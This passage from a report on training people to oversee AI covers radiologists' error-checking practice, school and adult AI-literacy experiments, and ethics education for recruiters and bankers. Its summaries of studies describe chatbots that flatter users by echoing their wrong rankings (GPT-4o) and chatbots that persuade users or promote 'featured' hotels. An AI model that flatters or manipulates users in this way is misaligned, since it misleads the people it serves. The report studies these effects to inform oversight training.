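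2. She then works through a list of 100 scans with the program switched on. It marks 50 of them as bleeding, and 10 of these marks are wrong. It passes the other 50 as normal, and 10 of these contain a bleed. The list mixes all the scans together, so she has to practise both searching when the program is silent and checking when it isn't.
3. For each scan, she notes what she saw and where before she accepts or overrules the program. This makes it harder to look without taking anything in.
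4. After every 20 scans, a colleague goes through the ones she got wrong and the ones where she rightly overruled the program.
5. She repeats the exercise a few weeks later with new scans, and then at intervals for as long as she does the job.
6. Finally, she takes a test with a program she has never used, such as one that looks for fractures.

The hospital should score missed bleeds and wrong marks separately. Suppose she finds 6 of the 10 bleeds the program missed and reports blood in 4 of the 40 normal scans. Her sensitivity when the program marks nothing is then Z(0.60) − Z(0.10), or about 1.5. If she overrules 3 of the 10 wrong marks and 2 of the 40 correct ones, her sensitivity when the program marks a scan is Z(0.30) − Z(0.05), or about 1.1. She would need more practice on wrong marks, and a single score for all 100 scans would have hidden this. Ten errors of each kind give only a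 rough picture of one person, so the hospital should judge the course by the whole group's results.

The practice list contains far more errors than she will meet on the ward, which could leave her too suspicious of the program. The hospital can reduce this risk by telling her the program's real error rates before she goes back to work. Feedback on her own performance alone may not give her an accurate picture of the program. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, a 2025 experiment, participants received immediate feedback on their performance with an automated aid, but their trust did not follow changes in the aid's reliability.

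*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, suggests that doctors practice on simulations with deliberately wrong AI recommendations, make a first assessment without the AI, and pause whenever its advice conflicts with what they find at the bedside. The review does not test these proposals.

The repetition and the final test have the least evidence behind them of any part of the course. The Berlin students worked for a couple of hours after their first failure, and the 45 people in the later experiment waited a week, so nobody knows whether a radiologist needs a refresher every month or every two years. None of these experiments switched people to a different aid. Practice at noticing faults the aid had missed did not carry over to noticing its wrong diagnoses, so a hospital has no reason to assume that practice will carry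 over to another program.

The hospital could find out at little extra cost whether training with one AI program helps radiologists catch errors in another. It could randomly assign some radiologists to take the course this spring and the rest to take it in the autumn, then give them all the same tests in summer. If the spring group caught more errors only with the bleeding program, the hospital would have to repeat the training for every new system it bought. If that group also did better with the fracture program, a single course might prepare staff for several systems.

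## Can schools and adult courses teach people to check AI?

Hospitals can train radiologists on the program they will oversee, but schools can't do the same for pupils because nobody knows which AI systems today's pupils will be using at thirty. What pupils learn about checking AI therefore has to carry over to systems that don't exist yet. Xie and Cullen nevertheless want education at every stage of life to build this ability, and many young people would already benefit from it. In a survey of 5,000 people aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries, 79% had used AI for homework or assignments, but only 47% had received guidance on how to use it. OpenAI, which supplies ChatGPT to schools, cites the survey in a report that *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026) summarises in Korean.

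### A workshop in a French middle school

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave a two-hour workshop to pupils aged 13 to 15, around the age when many start using chatbots, and looked at how they used a chatbot two days later.

The workshop began with how language models generate text, why their answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why a fluent answer may still be bad. The class discussed common problems in chatbots' answers. Then each small group received a goal and a prompt, which is the request a person types into a chatbot. They predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, and judged the result. If necessary, they rewrote the prompt or asked a follow-up question. None of these activities used the science exercises from the later test.

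In the test, each pupil had 90 minutes for six science exercises and could use a chatbot. The exercises were on paper, so pupils couldn't paste them into the chatbot. Each came with a suggested prompt, and pupils didn't know that three of their six prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Suppose an exercise asks whether an ice cube melts faster on a metal plate or a wooden one. A prompt that left out the plates and asked only "Why does ice melt?" would get a true answer that doesn't help.

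Pupils decided whether to use the suggested prompt or write their own, judged the chatbot's answer, asked a follow-up question if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words. The researchers compared 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 from other classes who hadn't.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
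| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The biggest difference was in follow-up questions. A pupil who accepts a poor prompt can still recover by noticing that the answer doesn't help and asking again. In the workshop group, pupils who asked again more often also wrote better answers. Workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Pupils without the workshop tended to write worse final answers when they replaced a good prompt with their own, but workshop pupils could do this without losing marks.

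Clerc and colleagues also measured how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones (their sensitivity, or d′). Pupils averaged 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, but a difference at least that large would occur about 15% of the time if the workshop had no effect on this ability. The researchers therefore suggest that the workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act when they noticed a problem. That would be useful, but both sensitivity scores are low, and workshop pupils still accepted about half of the poor prompts.

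Before the exercises, pupils also filled in two questionnaires, one about AI and one about how they monitor their own thinking. Their questionnaire scores had almost no correlation with their marks (0.01 and 0.04), and neither reliably predicted how they handled the prompts. A school that used only questionnaires would have learnt very little about what the workshop did.

### How far to trust the result

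The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and all the classes came from one school. They did not measure pupils' science ability beforehand, so the workshop classes may already have been better at science.

Many pupils also dropped out. Of the 162 who started, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, which took place near the end of the school year, and 19 more did not finish all six exercises. Between 22% and 26% of the workshop pupils were absent from the test. If they were less motivated than the rest, their absence made the workshop look better than it was. This could explain the small difference in marks. It is less likely to explain the difference in follow-up questions, because if all 27 had asked them as rarely as pupils without the workshop, the workshop group's rate would still have been about 51%.

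The comparison classes had no alternative lesson. Workshop pupils may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to question things, and done so when tested two days later. Nobody tested them again after a month or a year.

Clerc and colleagues also left three parts of checking AI out of the test: checking facts against other sources, noticing when a chatbot is flattering its user, and deciding not to use AI at all. Maria, the bus driver, needed all three when she asked about her tablets. Her prompt was quite clear, but she was hoping for a particular answer, and that caused the problem.

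### Reading about mistakes is not enough

A shorter lesson had a worse result in Estonia. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One took about four minutes to read and explained how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, what it gets wrong and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other was only a short introduction. Everyone then worked through eight maths puzzles meant for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a real answer from ChatGPT, and four of the answers were wrong.

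The table adds d′ and the response criterion c, which can be worked out from the group averages. Both are rough estimates because there were so few pupils.

| | Full text (19 pupils) | Short introduction (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected ChatGPT's right answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Criterion c | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The difference in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance, but the difference in right answers rejected probably isn't. The text seems to have made pupils more suspicious of answers in general, like the imaginary reviewer whose course taught her only to reject more. Yet the pupils who read it rated themselves better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

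Many pupils could not have checked the answers properly anyway. They rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times, and then chose the right answer from the four remaining options only 22 times (32%), when guessing would have given 25%. So some of them probably distrusted ChatGPT without seeing what was wrong. This supports the view that oversight depends on skill in the underlying work. That is a particular problem for schools, because pupils are beginners in nearly everything they ask a chatbot about. The Estonian researcher Kairit Tammets said in Research in Estonia's *Start with the teachers* (2025) that pupils without strong thinking skills may only copy AI's answers and need a solid foundation first.

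Other experiments with short texts have gone better. Puppart and Aru cite one in which five minutes of reading reduced both kinds of mistake, though it used a simulated AI system, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. But just urging people to be sceptical doesn't seem to work. *Study published*, a summary from the German research centre TRR 318, describes an experiment in which Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify geometric shapes with an AI whose advice got worse over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to make it worse.

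Asking people to reflect as they make a decision may help more than giving them a text to read beforehand. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) gave 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university reasoning tasks, and two thirds of them could discuss each task with ChatGPT. Half of those also got a brief prompt to reflect before giving their final answer. Students accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations without the prompt and 39.7% with it, and Ren reports that they did not start rejecting its advice indiscriminately.

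This is a feature of the screen, so it is an argument for better design, but it also suggests a goal for a course. Xie and Cullen want people to notice how they are thinking, and a pupil who had learnt to ask herself Ren's kind of question could use it with any chatbot. Another experiment would be needed to test whether she would remember to ask it at home, without a prompt on the screen.

### Two experiments with adults

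In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 adults living in the United States either watched a video on the history of AI or learnt about language models by pretending to be one and playing through the three main stages of its training.

1. In the first stage, they predicted the next word in a text, as a model does when it learns from large amounts of writing. Some examples showed how stereotypes get in, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman.
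2. In the second stage, they answered questions by imitating model answers.
3. In the third, they chose between two acceptable answers and learnt which one a scoring system preferred. This is roughly how developers teach a model to produce answers that people like.

A wrong choice raised the player's on-screen error score. The tutorial also showed how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

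Each participant then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots. The first asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, the second asked for money without giving a reason, and the third helped choose a hotel while promoting "featured" ones. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among people who had done the role play than among those who had watched the video. For example, if half of the video group were persuaded, about 37% of the role-play group would be, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to just under 50%.

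It isn't clear that the role players judged the chatbots better. Fewer of them gave money to each of the three chatbots, including the one collecting for a real charity, and refusing a good cause doesn't show good judgement. Among people who paid, the role players gave more on average to the charity ($72, compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43, compared with $61). These averages may reflect better judgement, but they cover only the people who chose to pay.

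The role players also rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups.

The second experiment dealt with a problem closer to Maria's, a chatbot that repeats its user's mistakes back to her. For *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) recruited 60 adults with little experience of chatbots. The participants ranked items by how useful they would be in an imagined emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. They did this for two emergencies before the training and two after it. The researchers compared the participants' rankings with experts' rankings.

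GPT-4o gave worse advice to people who started with worse rankings, because it tended to repeat their mistakes in its own list. Someone who ranked a useless item near the top was therefore likely to see it again in the advice, which would look like confirmation.

All 60 participants watched a video about AI that explained its tendency to flatter users. Then 28 of them learnt five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learnt five rules for avoiding flattery, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. When users had learnt the rules for avoiding flattery, GPT-4o was much less likely to put a user's wrong item in exactly the same place on its own list (odds ratio 0.26). But it carried over just as many wrong items in total, and this group's final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's.

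Since both groups watched the general video, the experiment can't show whether the video helped. It does suggest that skilled prompting can't fully make up for a chatbot's bias towards the text it has just received, and Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that the systems need to change.

| Study | Training | What people did afterwards | How they rated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop with practice | Accepted fewer poor prompts and asked more follow-up questions | Hardly changed |
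| Puppart and Aru | Four minutes of reading | Rejected more of ChatGPT's right answers, with no clear change for wrong ones | Better informed on two of three points |
| Fan and colleagues | Role play of a model's training | Gave in less often to persuasive chatbots, good and bad | More AI-literate |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Rules for avoiding flattery | Got fewer exact copies of their mistakes, but did no better in the end | Not reported |

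### What the meta-analyses measure

*The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026) combined the results of 16 articles on AI lessons in schools in a meta-analysis and found an average effect of 0.89 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.24). At that size, the average pupil who had the lessons would score higher than about 81% of pupils who hadn't. *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms* combined 64 studies from 2019 to 2023 and found almost the same average effect, 0.90.

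These effects are large for education, but their meaning depends on what the original studies counted as AI literacy. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) compared how AI-literate people think they are with how well they do on tests. In the three studies it pooled directly, with 2,765 participants, the correlation was 0.055, with a confidence interval that includes zero. One of the three studies dominates the average, so more research could change it. *A Bayesian meta-analysis of the association between AI literacy and self-efficacy* (Wan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.5 between students' AI literacy and their belief in their own abilities. The correlation was stronger in studies that used self-rating scales researchers had made themselves than in studies that used objective tests. So a lesson that makes pupils feel more capable may raise their scores on many scales even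 if it doesn't help them catch more errors.

Studies that find no effect are also less likely to be published. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* examined 67 meta-analyses of a related question, whether AI tools help people learn, and found severe publication bias. If research on AI lessons has the same problem, the true effect is smaller than 0.9.

The lessons differ a great deal. Gu and Ericson (2025), in *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education*, reviewed 124 studies and found that some treat AI as technology to understand, some as a tool to use and others as a force in society. Researchers and teachers agree on little about how to design lessons. An average result across such different courses doesn't tell a head teacher which one to buy. The best format can also depend on the topic. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), adults learnt from either interactive simulations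 or static lessons, and which worked better varied between topics such as fairness and language models.

### What large programmes teach

Estonia has gone further than most countries. Its AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with a plan to give 3,000 teachers and 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 free access to AI tools, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*. It is now expanding in general and vocational schools, according to Eurydice's *Estonia AI Leap initiative enhance learning and teaching*. Published targets for its total reach vary, with Euronews (2026) giving 48,000 pupils and 6,700 teachers over two years, and e-Estonia's *AI Leap 2025* giving nearly 58,000 pupils and 5,000 teachers by 2027.

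The programme aims to strengthen critical thinking and prevent what Euronews calls lazy AI use. Teachers meet in study circles, and pupils get a learning app called ITI that asks them questions instead of giving answers. The app resembles the chatbot with hints that prevented harm to pupils' maths in the Turkish experiment. It should help pupils keep thinking for themselves, but it gives them little practice in spotting chatbot answers that sound confident but are wrong, which they will meet outside school.

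The app became available to all pupils in the programme in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts and just under half of those used it each week, or fewer than one in five of the 20,000 pupils, according to Apolitical's case study *AI Leap*. In OpenAI's report, 182 people gave the app an average satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5. Ivo Visak, who leads the programme, said in ERR News' *AI Leap project lead* that pupils saw a lot of potential in the app but also found it "really annoying". That may not be a fault in an app that makes pupils do their own work, but they can't learn from it if they avoid it.

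Nobody has yet published results on whether AI Leap improves pupils' judgement. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation, reports that the programme is working with the University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI on a way to measure its effects. OpenAI's report contains no learning outcomes either. It warns that accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and recommends that governments commission independent evaluations that suppliers can't veto.

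For adults, the best-known course is probably Elements of AI, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched in 2018. More than a million people have signed up. It covers what AI is, how machine learning and neural networks work, and how AI may affect society. It also teaches Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. An overseer could use the rule to work out why most of a program's warnings turn out to be false alarms when real errors are rare. But a certificate shows only that someone completed the exercises, and no published study seems to have tested whether people who finish the course catch more of an AI's mistakes.

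### Preparing the teachers

Teaching time is a fairly small obstacle. If Estonia gave the French workshop to 48,000 pupils in classes of 25, it would need 1,920 two-hour sessions, or about 35 minutes per teacher if 6,700 teachers shared the work.

In Евроком's *Естония въвежда изкуствен интелект в училище* (2026), a Bulgarian report from a school in Tallinn, the educational technologist Ema Loore Sinitam says that many teachers still lack the skills to use AI effectively in class. Some ask ChatGPT for a lesson plan because they don't know what to do. Carmen Kiesel, who teaches German there, says that AI will simply give pupils the answer unless the teacher designs the task carefully, which takes more work beforehand.

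In the AI Leap survey that OpenAI cites, 794 of 828 teachers had used AI for work, and those who estimated their time savings reported an average of 1.8 hours a week. But a teacher who saves time by accepting AI's lesson plans may not be able to show pupils how to find the mistakes in them. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI Leap Estonia*, the programme's initial training includes learning software, an overview of AI technology and advice on adapting lessons to each pupil's needs. These topics would help a teacher use AI more than they would help her run an exercise with hidden errors.

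Teachers could borrow the exercise. Clerc and colleagues have published their workshop slides and script, though so far only in French. A workshop designed for a trained researcher to run may work less well when a tired teacher repeats it several times a week, so someone would have to test the version that schools use.

### Reaching the people who need it most

Access to AI was uneven even inside the French classroom. When the main chatbot failed, some pupils had to switch to another, and a few of them ended up using an older model. A national programme such as Estonia's can remove these differences by giving everyone the same tool, but advice on using it doesn't always reach everyone. A pupil at the Tallinn school said that perhaps 30 to 50 pupils in the whole school heard the staff's warning not to give ChatGPT personal information.

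Visak divides Estonia's older pupils into three groups. Some have decided not to use AI, some use it deliberately to understand their lessons, and others don't much care and use whatever makes schoolwork easier. The last group probably has the most to learn about checking AI, and is the least likely to open an app that refuses to give answers. Weekly usage figures can't show which groups use the app.

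Adult courses have this problem more severely because nobody has to take them. People who volunteer for adult education tend to be those who already have the most schooling, and there is some evidence that others would gain more. *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025), a small study of older adults who learnt about AI from an interactive tool, found that those with the lowest starting scores tended to improve the most. Part of that is a statistical effect, since people who score unusually low on one test tend to do better on the next anyway. But if some of the difference is real, voluntary courses will mostly teach the people who benefit least.

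A course could be held where such people already are. The depot could give Maria and the other drivers an hour of paid time to ask a chatbot health questions, with a nurse there to point out dangerous answers. Researchers could then compare depots with and without the course, and would learn more than they would from another study of people who volunteer for studies.

### Lessons that date and skills that fade

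In 2024, Puppart and Aru collected ChatGPT's wrong answers to puzzles for 13- and 14-year-olds. A teacher repeating the exercise with a current chatbot would probably struggle to find puzzles at that level that it gets wrong. She would have to use harder ones, which her pupils couldn't check, or keep the old screenshots, which pupils might dismiss as out of date. The lesson in the French workshop may also become outdated, since a newer chatbot is more likely to ask for the missing information itself.

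The parts of a lesson that depend least on the current technology should stay useful longest. A pupil can compare an answer with a second source, or ask whether it addresses the question, with any chatbot. Estonia's officials don't expect the programme itself to last for decades. A representative told e-Estonia that even three years is a long time in technology and that there is no reason to plan beyond that.

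No one knows how long the skills last either. Clerc and colleagues waited two days before testing pupils, and the other experiments tested people in the same session. An effect that fades within months would be of little use to a 15-year-old who starts overseeing a hiring program at thirty.

Estonia is well placed to find out, because it has tens of thousands of pupils in one programme. Researchers would need about 430 pupils, each assigned at random, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in d′ as small as the one in the French study (about a quarter of a standard deviation). Assigning whole classes would be easier for schools, but it would take about 950 pupils, or 38 classes, because classmates resemble one another a little. Half of the classes would do the workshop, and the others would get an equally long lesson on something else, so that both groups had the researchers' attention.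 All the pupils would then judge a mixture of right and wrong answers from a chatbot they hadn't used before, once after a week and again after a year. The study could finish before the first PISA test of media and AI literacy in 2029.

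## Can ethical judgement and attention to human needs be taught?

Someone who can spot a chatbot's wrong answers may still miss unfairness in a system that makes few mistakes, which is why Xie and Cullen add ethical discernment and awareness of human needs to AI literacy. Universities taught ethics to scientists, doctors and managers long before chatbots existed, so there is a fair amount of research on whether such courses work.

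### Rest's four components of moral behaviour

In the 1980s the American psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four components. A person has to notice that a situation raises a moral question, judge what would be right, intend to do it despite wanting other things, and then carry it out. She can be good at one of these and poor at another, and failing at any of them can stop her from doing the right thing.

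Suppose Ruth checks shortlists for a warehouse company. An AI tool ranks the applicants, and Ruth approves or changes each list before a depot manager sees it. The tool marks people down if they have been out of work in the past three years, and most of those affected are women who were looking after children. Ruth has a vague feeling that the lists look odd.

| Component | What Ruth has to do | How it can go wrong |
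|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Realise that the lists contain few parents returning to work, and that this may be unfair | She sees one list at a time, and a gap in a CV looks like a neutral fact |
| Judging | Work out whether the company has a good reason to count gaps | She assumes the tool must have found one |
| Intending | Put these applicants' chances ahead of filling the posts by Friday | Her bonus depends on speed, and no applicant has complained |
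| Acting | Put good applicants back on the list, report the pattern, and persist if her manager brushes her off | She gives up after the second unanswered email |

Rest's last component includes qualities such as courage and persistence. Ruth also needs what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, because persistence is no use if she can't change the list in the software.

The model helps explain why a good mark in an ethics exam can be a poor guide to how a student will act in practice. An exam usually presents a case that somebody has already recognised as a moral problem and asks what the person in it should do. That mainly tests judgement, and a student can give the brave answer without taking any risk herself. If Ruth's weak point is noticing the problem, or sending the third email, her mark won't show it.

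### What ethics courses achieve

Estimates of how much people learn from ethics courses range from minimal to sizeable. Antes, Murphy and colleagues (2009), in *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences*, pooled 26 evaluations and found a modest overall benefit. A later analysis of 66 studies, with 10,069 participants, found sizeable benefits and better results from more recent courses. In business ethics, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* (2009) found that 25 programmes had a minimal effect on people's ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness.

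The type of teaching makes some difference. In one comparison, two common approaches did considerably worse than the best ones. General discussion of ethical issues raised scores by 0.31 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and teaching people to follow norms raised them by 0.37. The average participant would therefore score higher than about 62% and 64%, respectively, of people who hadn't taken the course. In business ethics, *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017) found that focused workshops for professionals were especially effective. This suggests that Ruth would learn more from an afternoon of arguing over real shortlists with other recruiters than from a lecture on the meaning of fairness.

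Most of these results are scores on tests and questionnaires. *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, which analysed 75 effects from 30 studies, concludes that researchers should look at different learning outcomes separately, as Rest's model implies. In one experiment on research ethics teaching, participants improved in perspective-taking, moral courage and confidence that they could act morally, but not in moral judgement or knowledge of the rules. A course can therefore strengthen people's intentions without improving their judgement, although it is easier to report more courage on a questionnaire than to show it in a meeting.

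Few studies follow people long enough after training to see how they act. In medicine, *Bioethical knowledge in students and health professionals* reports that most of 16 training studies found gains in knowledge, attitudes, values or competencies. But *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* (Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 26 studies of medical ethics teaching and found that only eleven had a control group and only eight followed participants up.

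Studies of conduct have produced conflicting results. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers’ use of questionable research practices*, a 2019 experiment, tried to discourage scientists from practices that fall short of fraud but make research less reliable. The intervention did not work and, if anything, seemed to encourage them to rationalise those practices. The paper also cites evidence that research ethics courses can make trainees overconfident about their virtue and their ability to handle problems. Training with that effect might make overseers worse at their job.

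*Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* describes a more encouraging result from two randomised trials by Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues. Students who took classes on animal ethics afterwards ate less meat at a local restaurant. So teaching ethics can change conduct, at least when the lesson concerns one specific choice that students make for themselves and can easily change. Ruth's situation is harder because she has to recognise the problem without a lecturer's help and then inconvenience her manager.

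None of these reviews concerned AI. The courses taught people about the dilemmas of their own professions, so the reviews are indirect evidence on whether a course could prepare someone to oversee a hiring tool.

### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory AI

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested what professionals do when an AI gives discriminatory advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the three-stage experiment.

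1. In Italy and Germany, 528 people played the part of applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.
2. The researchers trained AI models to predict these results. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.
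3. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. They earned more if the applicants they chose did better.

The researchers told participants which AI they had. Those with the generic AI learnt that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

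The warning made no measurable difference. Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In the terms of signal detection theory, they were strict but not sensitive, because they rejected plenty of advice but were no more likely to reject it when it came from the discriminatory system.

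Their decisions still moved towards the AI's preferences. Without AI, participants slightly favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and also disadvantaged Italians. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the fuller account, finds that the shift against women occurred among male participants and that the generic AI had a weaker effect on female participants.

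One might defend the overrides by saying that experienced professionals saw something in the applicants that the AI missed. The results don't support that.

| | Applicants the professionals chose | Applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: points repaid, no AI | 109.1 | |
| Banking: points repaid, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Banking: points repaid, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: sums solved, no AI | 59.1 | |
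| Hiring: sums solved, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Hiring: sums solved, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Professionals who worked without AI did about as well as chance, and AI didn't improve their choices. The AI's lead may be exaggerated, because the researchers didn't test their models on a separate set of applicants. Predicting how well strangers do arithmetic from their age and income is also an odd task for a recruiter.

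### Their own preferences and their employers'

Before the experiment, participants said which kinds of applicants they preferred, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer their own nationality. The more strongly someone had expressed a preference for women or for Italians, the more often they chose them, and this link was about equally strong with either AI and with none. The fair AI couldn't discriminate by nationality, but participants made the final decision, and the AI didn't change how Germans treated Italians.

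Employers' preferences came up only in follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants. The interviewees generally put their employer's instructions ahead of their own view of fairness, and some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One interviewee from finance asked, "Whose perspective are we taking? The candidate or the bank?" Most didn't know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. Interviews with 13 volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are or whether they affected choices in the experiment.

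The experiment also gave recruiters a small financial incentive to discriminate, and real employers can offer stronger ones. A recruiter who always followed the generic AI would have earned about 60 cents more than one who always followed the fair AI, and average earnings were about €6.

In Rest's terms, it is hard to tell where these professionals failed. The researchers had already pointed out much of the problem, yet participants rated the two AIs as equally fair. They may not have taken in the warning, or they may have thought it acceptable to use gender and nationality as predictors. If they did think it was wrong, money or loyalty to an employer may have mattered more to them. Each failure would need a different lesson, and a general course on fairness could easily leave out the one they needed.

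Nobody trained the participants, so the experiment doesn't show whether a course would have helped. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend training for overseers to reinforce an organisation's fairness norms, along with clear guidelines on when to override an AI. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), also suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such data could teach Ruth to notice patterns in her decisions. A monthly report might show her that she had put 12 of 40 men with career gaps back on the lists (30%), but only 3 of 60 women (5%). She could never have seen that difference in a single shortlist, but she would still need to want to do something about it.

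### When needs conflict or do harm

Ruth's decisions affect people who need different things. A mother returning to work needs a fair chance, and probably an income soon. The depot manager needs ten people by Monday. The staff already there need colleagues who turn up, since they cover for those who don't. An overseer who thought only about the applicants or only about the manager would miss much of this.

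Some needs are real but dangerous to meet. Suppose an applicant tells Ruth that he is behind on his rent and asks her to overlook a failed eyesight test for a job driving a forklift. He does need the money, but hiring him as a driver could get someone crushed. She might instead offer him a job packing boxes. Other requests sound like needs but aren't. A manager who says he needs people who will "fit in" may mean that he likes people who resemble him.

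Xie and Cullen suggest that professional courses combine AI literacy with ethical reasoning through scenarios and deliberation. Cases like these would suit that well. A trainer could have one recruiter play the rejected mother and another play the manager, and have each explain what they would lose. It is unclear whether this would change recruiters' decisions about real applicants.

The best-measured kind of teaching in this area is empathy training for doctors. *A systematic review identifying effective teaching methods and their combinations*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled 109 comparisons and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.60), enough to put the average trained doctor ahead of about 69% of untrained ones. Programmes that included direct instruction had larger effects than those that didn't (0.61 against 0.24). Programmes with two teaching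 methods had larger effects than those with three, so adding more methods may not help. There were signs of publication bias, which usually hides studies with smaller effects, but the statistical correction suggested that the missing studies had larger ones.

These figures measure levels of empathy, so they don't show whether the doctors treated anyone differently afterwards. The Joint Research Centre's experiment doesn't test the value of listening to the people affected, because participants never spoke to an applicant and saw only six characteristics of each. The case for teaching overseers to recognise needs therefore rests mostly on its plausibility.

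People may empathise more easily with those who resemble them, and the professionals in the experiment already preferred applicants of their own nationality, gender and age. If training made Ruth feel more strongly for applicants whose lives were like hers, it could make her less fair. A course would have to direct her attention to the applicants whose lives she finds hardest to imagine.

Listening also has risks as well as benefits. One interviewee, who works in finance, said that staff could depart from the AI's recommendation on a loan with a good justification, such as having spoken to the customer and found them credible. That gives customers a chance to explain what is missing from the data, but it also gives charming customers an advantage. Other interviewees wanted more background, such as whether an applicant was married or lived in social housing, and one pointed out that such details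 can quickly lower a person's score.

### Whose ethics would overseers learn?

A critic could accept that ethics courses work and still object to giving them to overseers. People disagree about what is right, so "ethical discernment" is unlike a radiologist's trained ability to see a bleed on a scan. A course that marks some answers as discerning would teach the opinions of whoever wrote it. If the employer writes it, overseers may learn to treat company policy as the ethical standard.

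Ruth's tool shows how deep the disagreement can be. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and the tool passes 120 of the men and 30 of the women.

- Someone who thinks fairness means applying the same rule to everyone would find nothing wrong, because the tool treats a gap in a man's CV exactly like a gap in a woman's.
- Someone who thinks fairness means similar chances for each group would object that 60% of the men got through and only 30% of the women.

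*Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that a provider can state how accurate its system should be, but oversight also has to protect fundamental rights, and views of which outcome is correct and unbiased can change over time. Anyone trying to prove automation bias may therefore have to rely on expert testimony for now.

The usual reply is that a course can teach Ruth to notice that two standards conflict and to explain the conflict to someone with authority to resolve it, without settling the dispute itself. She might write that counting career gaps halves women's chances, that the company hasn't shown that people with gaps do the job worse, and that dropping the rule would mean interviewing more people. A recruiter who favoured keeping the rule could write an equally good note. An examiner could mark both notes on whether they identify who loses under each option and what evidence is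 missing, without marking the conclusion.

This reply works well for noticing and explaining, which a trainer can assess without taking sides. It isn't completely neutral, because somebody has to choose the cases. If a course never mentions career gaps, its graduates will be less likely to look for them. The law also settles some questions. Under EU law, an employer needs an objective justification for a neutral-looking rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage, so a trainer can tell Ruth that "we treat everyone the same" isn't a sufficient answer. People can still disagree about which justifications are good enough.

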